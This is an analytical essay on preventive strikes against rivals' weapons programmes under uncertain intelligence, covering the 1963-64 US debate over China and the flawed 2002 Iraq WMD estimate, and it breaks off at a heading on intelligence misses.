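# Using force on uncertain intelligence about a rival's dangerous programme

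## What the decision is and why states consider striking early

On the night of 12 June 2025, Israel began airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, senior military commanders and nuclear scientists. The Israel Defense Forces called the operation "preemptive". The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* points out that Prime Minister Netanyahu's speech leaned towards preventive self-defence instead.

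A preemptive strike hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. A preventive strike hits a target that is not about to attack anyone, to stop a threat that may arise later. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a state strikes preemptively because it would rather strike first than second, and preventively because it would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt is the standard example of preemption, and its 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, is the standard example of prevention. Preemption is much easier to justify under international law than prevention.

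Official usage blurs the line between preemption and prevention. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes on enemies that were nowhere near attacking. RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum and says that striking first is more attractive the more certain the enemy's attack is and the more a state gains by not waiting for it. Prevention is at the uncertain end. A government that fears an attack tomorrow can look for troops and aircraft on the move, but one that fears a bomb in five years has to rely on an estimate, which is its intelligence service's written judgement on a question that observation cannot settle.

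The idea of striking early dates back to the start of the nuclear age. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime project to build the atomic bomb, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that tried. In *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, Malin (2009) sets that passage beside similar statements by Israeli, Russian and later American leaders.

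### Four questions

Anyone making the case for a preventive strike on a weapons programme has to establish whether the programme exists, what it is for, how near it is to success, and whether force can stop it. People can easily mistake a confident answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

States can sometimes tell easily whether a rival has a dangerous programme. Nobody in Washington in 1963 doubted that China had a nuclear programme, but in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over programmes that had lapsed years before.

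A programme's purpose is harder to judge, because the same plant can serve a power station or a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that France supplied Osirak for peaceful use only, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, had it under safeguards. India, however, drew on a civilian research reactor from Canada for its first nuclear test in 1974. States must also judge what the rival would do with a weapon, since a bomb meant to deter attack is a very different prospect from one meant for conquering neighbours. A State Department study of October 1963, described by the National Security Archive, found that a bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory.

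Estimates of how soon a programme will succeed can vary widely even when everyone agrees that it exists. In December 1960 a CIA estimate put China's first nuclear test in 1963. Two months later Air Force planners thought it might come in late 1961, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. In July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that the test was still years away. It took place in October 1964.

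Whether force can stop a programme depends heavily on how many important sites it has and whether the attacker knows about them all. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility. Fuhrmann, writing around 2012, listed six in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi plants survived partly because American planners did not know that they existed or where they were. Even when an attacker is sure that a programme exists, it may therefore be unsure whether particular sites do.

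Doubts about the four questions also compound. Suppose a government judges that the programme exists, that it is for weapons, that it is close enough to matter and that a strike would stop it, and is 80 percent sure of each judgement. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four judgements are right is about 41 percent.

### The commitment problem

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell gave the most influential explanation of why a state would fight over a weapon that its rival does not yet have and might never use.

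The argument starts from the premise that war is wasteful. Fighting destroys part of what two states are quarrelling over, so some peaceful division of it should leave both better off than war would. If both know roughly how a war would go, they ought to be able to find that division. This is harder when one state is getting stronger, because terms that suit both sides today reflect their current strength. The rising state will be able to demand more later, and no authority above the two can hold it to an earlier promise, even a sincere one. Because of this commitment problem, the declining state may prefer war now to the terms it expects later.

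In a simple example, two states divide 100 units of something both want, once today and once tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes everything in both rounds and each side loses 10 units to the fighting. One state, the declining one, would win today with a probability of 70 percent. Its rival is building a weapon, and once the weapon is ready, that chance drops to 30 percent.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
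|---|---|---|
| War today | 70 + 70 − 10 = 130 | 30 + 30 − 10 = 50 |
| A 70–30 split, kept in both rounds | 140 | 60 |
| Everything conceded today, new terms tomorrow | 100 + 20 = 120 | 0 + 80 = 80 |

Both states would prefer the steady 70–30 split to war, but it will not hold. Tomorrow the declining state could expect only 20 units from fighting (30 minus the 10 lost in war), so the rising state can keep 80 and leave it 20. The declining state foresees this. Even if the rising state hands over all 100 units today, the most it can offer, the declining state would get 120 in total, less than the 130 it expects from war today. So they fight, even though neither has misjudged anything and fighting destroys 20 units they could have shared.

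The result depends on the size of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, tomorrow's terms would leave it 40 units, and the rival could keep the peace by conceding 90 or more today. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the chance falls below 40 percent. A sudden, large shift may therefore rule out a deal that a slow or modest one would allow, and governments tend to see a rival's first nuclear weapon as a shift of that kind.

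A limited strike on the programme brings smaller losses than war and aims to prevent the shift in power. In the example, a strike certain to hold the balance at 70 percent would leave the declining state with at least 60 units tomorrow instead of 20, a gain of 40. If the strike has an even chance of working, the expected gain is 20, minus the losses from the strike and any response by the rival.

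All of this assumes that the balance of power will shift. When the rival's weapon is only suspected, the same reasoning can lead a state into a war to prevent a shift that was never going to happen.

### The reply from deterrence

The main reply is that the threat of retaliation will restrain a nuclear-armed rival as it has restrained others. On this view, the declining state's position in the example would not collapse from 70 to 30. A rival that cannot use its weapon without inviting its own destruction may not gain many extra units in bargaining.

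There is some evidence for this. Fuhrmann cites his study with Todd Sechser of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get their way. But the finding concerns only explicit demands. A state could still use its arsenal as a shield while fighting conventional wars, and that would not show up in the data.

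In the late 1940s and early 1950s, several Air Force generals and other senior American officers argued for war with the Soviet Union before it built up an arsenal. Truman and Eisenhower refused. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 75 percent of respondents rejected going to war while the United States still had the advantage, and less than 14 percent supported it. RAND finds that the advocates compared casualties now with casualties later and left out nearly everything else, including what to do with the Soviet Union after defeating it. Eisenhower reportedly said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Deterrence went on to cost trillions of dollars, but RAND estimates that a preventive war would probably have killed millions of people and ended with Soviet control of continental Europe.

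The reply is weakest when the rival's leaders do not seem to care about survival, and people who favour striking early usually describe their rival that way. Moscow's critics described Soviet leaders this way in 1950, and President Kennedy described Mao this way a decade later.

### China, 1963–64

Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the Chinese Communists "loom as our major antagonists in the late 60s and beyond". He told a French minister that they would be ready to sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own people for Mao's policies. His advisers were mostly calmer. They worried that China might bully its neighbours, that India might build a bomb in response, that Beijing might pass the technology to Egypt, and that in the long run the United States would need expensive missile defences.

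In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Secretary of Defense a study of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities, and Burr and Richelson report that the Chiefs admitted there was "no guarantee" any of them would work. In July Kennedy cabled his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, asking him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself "or accept U.S. action aimed in this direction". Khrushchev was not interested, and no record shows that Harriman mentioned a strike to him. Within weeks the Pentagon had asked the Chiefs for a plan to attack with conventional weapons. They answered in December that such an attack was feasible but that planners should consider using nuclear weapons for it. Other ideas included sending in Taiwanese saboteurs and an "accidental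 drop" on the Chinese sites, which a senior official named Foster suggested. It is unclear how anyone could have staged such an accident so deep inside China, as Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out.

It is hard to say how close all this came to a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, writing "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. In RAND's fuller account of the exchange, a staff member had complained that Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, was "poking around in the pre-emptive action field", and asked whether the White House wanted that. Bundy was approving Rostow's inquiries rather than a strike. Historians also disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind when he cabled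 Harriman.

The strongest opposition came from Robert Johnson, one of Rostow's planners. In studies from 1963 and 1964, he argued that a Chinese bomb would sharpen existing problems without creating new ones, because American nuclear superiority would still deter Beijing. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", he wrote, in a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He also pointed out that the United States could not be sure of finding every production site, and that China could rebuild whatever it lost. He expected the political damage from a strike to be heavy and lasting.

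In September 1964, with a Chinese test apparently close, Henry Rowen of the Defense Department criticised this view as "excessively cheery". He conceded that the first Chinese weapons would matter little, but argued that the Soviet arsenal had also started small and that its growth over 15 years had greatly affected American policy. He proposed a limited conventional air attack on two key installations, which he hoped would set the programme back by two to five years. Johnson answered that a single attack would not be enough. Rostow and Robert Komer of the White House staff asked whether an American attack might set a precedent for Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities.

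President Johnson had in effect already decided on 15 September, when he approved his senior advisers' position that the United States should not attack alone and unprovoked, but should sound out the Soviets about joint measures, possibly including military action. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and got the impression that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested a bomb on 16 October. RAND concludes that neither president was persuaded to strike because the political damage looked too great and the benefits far from certain.

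American analysts had expected the test to use a plutonium bomb, but the debris pointed to uranium-235. They had misjudged China's progress on the plant that could produce it. Anyone planning a strike in 1964 would therefore have been wrong about how China was making its bomb, which supports Johnson's doubts about striking.

Later events also favoured his view of the stakes. The American record shows no talk of a strike after the test, China never used the weapon, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. But some of the fears had a basis. India tested a device in 1974. Soviet leaders had shown little concern about the problem in 1963, but during a border crisis in 1969 they seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities themselves.

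Johnson and Rowen largely agreed about the logic of preventive war but disagreed about how much the balance of power would shift. Johnson thought American superiority was so large that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance, in which case the commitment problem gives no reason to fight. Rowen was considering the balance 15 years ahead. The history supports Johnson, but it is one case, and the stronger side was a superpower with an overwhelming arsenal. A small state facing a hostile neighbour of similar size could accept Johnson's reasoning and still conclude that a few bombs would shift the balance enough to give it a reason to fight.

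### When states attack, and when they only consider it

In 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to collect all the cases of states attacking nuclear facilities or seriously considering it. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) describes their dataset, which has two parts. The first covers every instance since 1941 in which a state struck nuclear facilities, in wartime or peacetime. The state had to have authorised the force and intended it to delay the target's acquisition of a bomb. The second covers every known instance in which a state seriously considered striking but did not. For these cases, a leader or cabinet-level official had to have authorised an attack, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private deliberations.

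By this count, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times. Most of the attacks came during wars, including the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq's strikes on each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. As of January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. That figure excludes the American and British strikes on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998.

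States have also considered strikes that they did not carry out. Fuhrmann's survey describes ten pairs of would-be attacker and target before 2000, such as the United States and China. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa's programme in the 1970s and did not get it. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk war with North Korea until a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

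States are much more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they have a history of violent conflict with the target or when the target is authoritarian. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although some democracies also built bombs (Britain, France and India) or considered it (Australia). Conflicting foreign-policy interests also raise the odds. Fuhrmann suggests that the chance of success and the likely negative consequences should matter too, and officials do discuss them, but he notes that many of these factors were statistically insignificant. The data therefore provide stronger evidence that states act out of fear of the rival than that they calculate whether a strike would work.

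These results need some care because the numbers are small, and rivalry and authoritarian rule often go together. The list of cases that states considered and dropped is certainly too short, since it depends on which archives have opened. Intent is also hard to establish in wartime. Iraq's raids on the Iranian reactor at Bushehr were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets, and might well have happened even if nobody had suspected Iran of wanting a bomb. Totals also vary a good deal with the definition. Malin lists nine cases up to 2009, while a researcher writing in Lawfare counts 70 attacks since 1942 by including assassinations, sabotage and cyber weapons.

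In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and Iran's facilities were too dispersed for a strike to achieve much. In 2024 the two countries openly attacked each other's territory, so the first reason no longer applied. Israel struck in June 2025 even though the second still did.

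## Reading the intelligence estimate

On 1 October 2002 the US National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the country's intelligence agencies, issued a 90-page estimate called *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Nearly all of its main judgements were wrong. Senators had asked for the estimate about three weeks earlier, during the debate over going to war. The agencies had never before produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry.

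Several inquiries later saw the raw reports behind the estimate, so outsiders can now trace many of its claims to their sources. The fullest account is *Case Study*, a chapter of the March 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. For the facts about Iraq, the commission relied on the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion.

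To take an estimate apart, a reader writes out its claims one by one, traces each to its sources, checks whether those sources are independent of each other, looks for dissents, and asks what analysts would have seen if the claim were false. The three main claims about Iraq look like this:

| Claim in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Main evidence | Findings after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological weapons and mobile plants to make them | High | One defector | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92; no sign of mobile plants |
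| Iraq has chemical weapons and is making more | High | Satellite pictures of tanker trucks | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | Moderate | Attempts to buy aluminium tubes | The programme ended in 1991 |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that could fly further than the United Nations allowed.

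### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that they were most likely meant as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The Department of Energy, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for the Nasser, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

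The CIA argued both that the tubes suited centrifuges and that they did not suit rockets. On rockets it relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose specialists in conventional weapons thought the tubes a very poor choice. But the Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser, a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Its tubes were of the same alloy, size and wall thickness, and the Energy Department had circulated the details in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Iraqis had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's opinion looked like independent support from the best-qualified experts, but those experts had not compared the tubes with the Nasser's.

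The other half of the argument, over whether the tubes were suitable for enriching uranium, was more evenly balanced. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they could do it, though badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with these tubes to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and before 1991 it had built a carbon-fibre prototype with four to five times the capacity of each. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would settle for a worse design if it could build it, and that older aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without much foreign help.

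All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this to policymakers. But that would have been just as true if Iraq was buying the tubes for rockets. The price didn't distinguish between the two uses either. The estimate treated the "high" price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, yet an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser tolerances.

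The declassified summary, available as FAS's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), contains the dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) wrote that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full nuclear programme. It pointed out that Iraq was buying very large quantities of the tubes and making unusually little effort to hide the purchases. INR still believed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons.

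The Energy Department rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this on other purchases, activity at suspect sites, the regrouping of nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told the WMD Commission that they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The words "most agencies" hid this disagreement within the majority over whether the tubes were essential or irrelevant. A reader who agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes, and with the CIA that the other evidence was not enough without them, would have sided with INR. An Energy Department analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding.

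The rocket explanation left some puzzles. Iraq was asking for tighter tolerances than its rockets seemed to need, yet just before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes made at home. The Survey Group put this down largely to bureaucracy. Engineers afraid of their superiors had tightened the specifications, hoping to make the rockets more accurate or to look as if they were doing something. An outsider could hardly have guessed that, which is a reason to be wary of treating every oddity in a rival's purchases as a clue.

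### Curveball and the trucks

The claim about mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed on what he said, but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA's human-intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to vet him, because it saw itself as a conduit and thought vetting was the analysts' job. The analysts could only judge whether his story was technically plausible. That was apparently all they meant when they called him "credible" in the estimate, though most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

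The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. Curveball supplied a hundred reports, and three other sources supplied one each. One of the three was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the DIA had already issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. Nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three retracted his story in 2003.

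Analysts could also check his story against satellite pictures available in 2001, which showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly used. The analysts set this evidence aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure put up to fool satellites.

Doubts about Curveball had been building for some time. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and had suffered a breakdown. The representative warned that his service would deny this if asked. In December a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball. An analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically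 accurate and corroborated, and she prevailed.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he had warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin, but both deny it. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts on to Powell. Curveball claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants in 1998, but investigators later established that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and then withdrew all his reporting.

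The chemical weapons claim rested on a chain of inferences from satellite pictures. Analysts saw a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the analysts took them as a sign of chemical weapons. Because there were many shipments, they inferred that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and from that they inferred that it had resumed production within the past year. If the trucks were carrying water or fighting fires, they were not evidence for any of these conclusions. At each step the analysts treated the previous conclusion as settled, a habit that the commission calls layering.

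The apparent increase in truck traffic may not have been real. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and in March 2002 it extended the coverage to depots it had not regularly photographed before. Analysts began to see more activity that same month, without knowing how much the coverage had changed.

The chemical claim also depended on the biological one. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had few chemical weapons left. Curveball's reports reversed this, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the estimate would have seen two judgements made with high confidence and could not have known that one supported the other.

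### Concealment as evidence

Analysts had good reasons to distrust Iraq. After the 1991 war they learned that it had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than almost anyone had thought. The agencies had missed most of a real programme, and Iraq went on hiding documents and equipment from inspectors for years. In 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, defected, and Iraq then admitted to much larger biological and chemical programmes than it had declared. In 1998 it stopped cooperating with inspectors altogether.

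Analysts came to read almost any evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. When human sources said Iraq had no banned weapons, intelligence officers tended to treat their reports as disinformation. A CIA memorandum even cited "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that the mobile plants were well hidden.

Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other. Saddam was likely to be secretive if he had weapons, but analysts also needed to ask how likely he was to be secretive if he had none. He had reasons to be secretive in that case too. According to the Survey Group, he wanted the UN to lift its sanctions but was afraid to let Iran see how weak he was. He had also destroyed weapons in secret in 1991 without keeping proper records, so Iraq later struggled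 to prove that it had destroyed them. He told his senior officers only in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and they were surprised.

Analysts could hardly have known all that, but in twelve years the agencies never wrote a paper on the possibility that Saddam had got rid of his weapons. The intelligence officer responsible for the region told the commission that the idea would have been very hard to publish, even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

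### What the inspectors reported

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. Hans Blix led the team looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA led the nuclear inspections. Before the inspectors left in March 2003, they had a chance to test much of what the intelligence agencies had claimed.

In his first major report to the Security Council, on 27 January 2003, Blix said Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted the need to disarm. His inspectors had found some empty chemical warheads, and Iraq's long declaration to the UN had not accounted for materials missing since the 1990s. By 14 February they had still found no stocks of banned weapons. On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the UN range limit, that searches had found no evidence of mobile biological plants, and that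 checking the remaining questions would take months. By the time the inspectors withdrew on 18 March, they had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites.

ElBaradei went further, saying on 7 March that three months of inspections had turned up no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The IAEA thought the tubes were probably for rockets. It had also found that documents purporting to show a deal for 500 tons of uranium from Niger were forged. One of them dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The CIA could have obtained copies the previous October but had not studied them. It agreed with the IAEA four days after ElBaradei spoke, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

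All this changed few minds in Washington or London. Officials there put the burden of proof on Iraq, so an absence of weapons did not count as compliance. They also remembered that inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Vice President Dick Cheney made that point on television on 16 March, when he said he thought ElBaradei was wrong. By then a large invasion force was waiting in Kuwait.

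Some of this resistance was reasonable. Suppose an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had hidden chemical weapons, and thought inspectors had a 70 percent chance of missing them. After the inspectors found nothing, the official should still have been about 86 percent sure. A nuclear programme of the kind the CIA described would have been harder to miss, because it needed thousands of centrifuges and a plant to house them. If the official was also 90 percent sure of that programme, and inspectors had only a 10 percent chance of missing it, finding nothing should have lowered the official's confidence to about 47 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the nuclear findings deserved much more weight than they received.

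### From the full text to the public summary

On 4 October 2002, three days after the classified estimate, the CIA published a short unclassified paper on the same subject. The key judgements were almost identical, according to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the Senate committee's 2004 report, but the public paper contained far less detail and left out some important material.

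The classified key judgements begin "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that". *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, by a committee of the Australian Parliament, marks the words that the public did not see. The classified text included an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, followed by an estimate of 100 to 500 metric tons. The public paper gave a few hundred tons without the admission. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's own nuclear experts. It also did not name the Air Force, whose intelligence chief doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents.

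Even people cleared to read the full estimate could easily miss how thin the evidence was. Its drafters twice said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before conceding, on page 13, that they knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 war. The President's daily intelligence briefing was worse, because its short articles left little room for doubt, some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them, and repeated items from a single source could look like a growing body of evidence.

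### Probability and confidence

Phrases such as "high confidence" are easy to misread. A probability is how likely an analyst thinks a claim is to be true, while a confidence level describes how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it tossed may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent. The first should have high confidence in that figure and the second should have little, because a few tosses could change the second person's estimate.

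In the 2002 estimate, the agencies gave some judgments as probabilities, such as "chances are even" that Iraq's biological programme included smallpox. They also said they had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam would use his weapons. But for the most important claims, they attached a confidence level to a flat assertion that Iraq had the weapons, and a reader could not tell whether that meant a probability of 75 percent or 99 percent. The WMD Commission found that the agencies had not explained these terms well and that readers did not understand them.

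The distinction also shows that part of the error was visible before the war. Nobody could have been certain in October 2002 that Iraq had no biological weapons, but the agencies knew that their evidence for the mobile plants came mostly from one man whom they had never been allowed to question. That evidence would not have justified high confidence even if he had been telling the truth.

American intelligence agencies have since adopted stricter rules. A 2015 directive ties verbal terms to numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. It also bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence.

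Many officials have resisted giving probabilities as numbers, partly because they fear that a precise figure makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to take risks. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested that fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Their subjects were national security professionals, including military officers and civilian officials studying at the US National War College. In one survey experiment, participants read about proposed military actions, such as a hostage rescue. The researchers randomly varied whether the descriptions gave the chances in words or numbers. Participants then said how strongly they supported the action and how willing they were to wait for more information.

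Participants who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather more information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But in a second experiment, where participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among those who were worst at estimating. A leader therefore has good reason to ask for numbers, but also reason to ask how accurate the analyst's past numbers have been. Since the military decisions were hypothetical, the experiments cannot show how much difference a percentage would have made to a president already inclined to go to war.

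### Was the judgement reasonable?

The official inquiries largely agree about what went wrong. In July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the estimate's judgements "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", as quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The Silberman–Robb commission blamed poor collection, weak checking of sources, and a reasonable suspicion that had become a presumption.

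In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making its weaknesses clear. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that nobody had examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons. The British and American findings differ on whether Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Butler thought Britain's claim that it had was well founded, because the claim rested on intelligence other than the forged Niger documents. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991.

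Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for decades, thought the American inquiries had been too quick to blame the wrong answer on bad methods. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that it was reasonable to infer from Saddam's history and behaviour that he had weapons, and that no other explanation looked more plausible at the time. Better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

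The WMD Commission partly agrees. It says the only sensible conclusion was that Iraq still had some chemical weapons capability, and that even a serious look at Saddam's motives would probably not have changed that conclusion. It objects to the further claims that Iraq was making new weapons and had large stocks of them. It is much harsher about the tubes, because whether they matched an Iraqi rocket was a technical question that analysts could have answered at the time.

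Jervis's defence therefore works better for chemical and biological weapons than for the nuclear programme. Competent work on the tubes would have removed the CIA's main reason for thinking that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and left it with a view close to INR's. This matters to anyone considering force, because the prospect of an Iraqi bomb was among the strongest arguments for acting soon. Careful analysts in 2002 might have concluded that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons and wanted a nuclear programme, but that there was little evidence it had started one.

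### The dispute over political pressure

The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimate. All the analysts it interviewed said nobody had made them change a judgement, and the Senate committee's 2004 report reached a similar conclusion. Some of the timing supports these findings. Curveball's reports began to raise the estimate of Iraq's biological weapons programme in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA took its position on the tubes before the attacks of September 2001. Jervis adds that the administration pressed hardest on supposed links between Saddam and al-Qaeda, but the CIA did not give it the conclusions it wanted.

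Critics who suspect undue influence on the 2002 estimate also have evidence. As late as December 2000, the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the change between such papers and the 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a July 2002 draft of the CIA's public paper, written well before the estimate it was supposed to summarise. British minutes from the same month record the head of MI6 saying, after a visit to Washington, that the intelligence was being "fixed around the policy".

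The analysts told the commission that, with war approaching and American troops likely to face whatever Iraq had, they had leaned towards worst-case analysis. The estimate's readers were not told this. An analyst can make that adjustment without being ordered to, and may not think of it as pressure, so asking analysts whether anyone pressured them would not reveal every kind of influence.

The commission had no mandate to investigate how officials used the intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) did examine this, although some members dissented. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the report indicated that some of the administration's inaccurate statements had not come from the agencies' judgements. The evidence that officials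 overstated the case in public is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made analysts change their judgements. The administration had been making that case for weeks before senators asked for an estimate, which suggests that its policy did not depend on the estimate's conclusions.

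## How often such estimates have been wrong

The 2002 estimate on Iraq was a false alarm, but intelligence agencies have also missed real programmes. The best-known errors go in both directions:

| Case | What officials believed | How sure they were | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | First bomb in mid-1953 | "Most probable" date | Test in August 1949 | Calls for a huge US military build-up |
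| Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | Up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961 | Agencies disagreed | Four | Satellite pictures corrected the figure |
| India, 1974 | A test within several years | Roughly even odds | Test in May 1974 | No warning reached Washington |
| Iraq before 1991 | Bomb five to ten years away | No published probability | Much closer | Inspectors found the programme after the war |
| India, 1998 | No test expected soon | No alert in force | Tests in May 1998 | Pakistan tested the same month |
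| Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998 | Factory linked to nerve agent and Osama bin Laden | Confident in public, divided in private | Never confirmed | US missiles destroyed it |
| Iraq, 2002 | Active weapons programmes | High confidence, moderate on nuclear | Programmes had lapsed | Invasion |

### Misses

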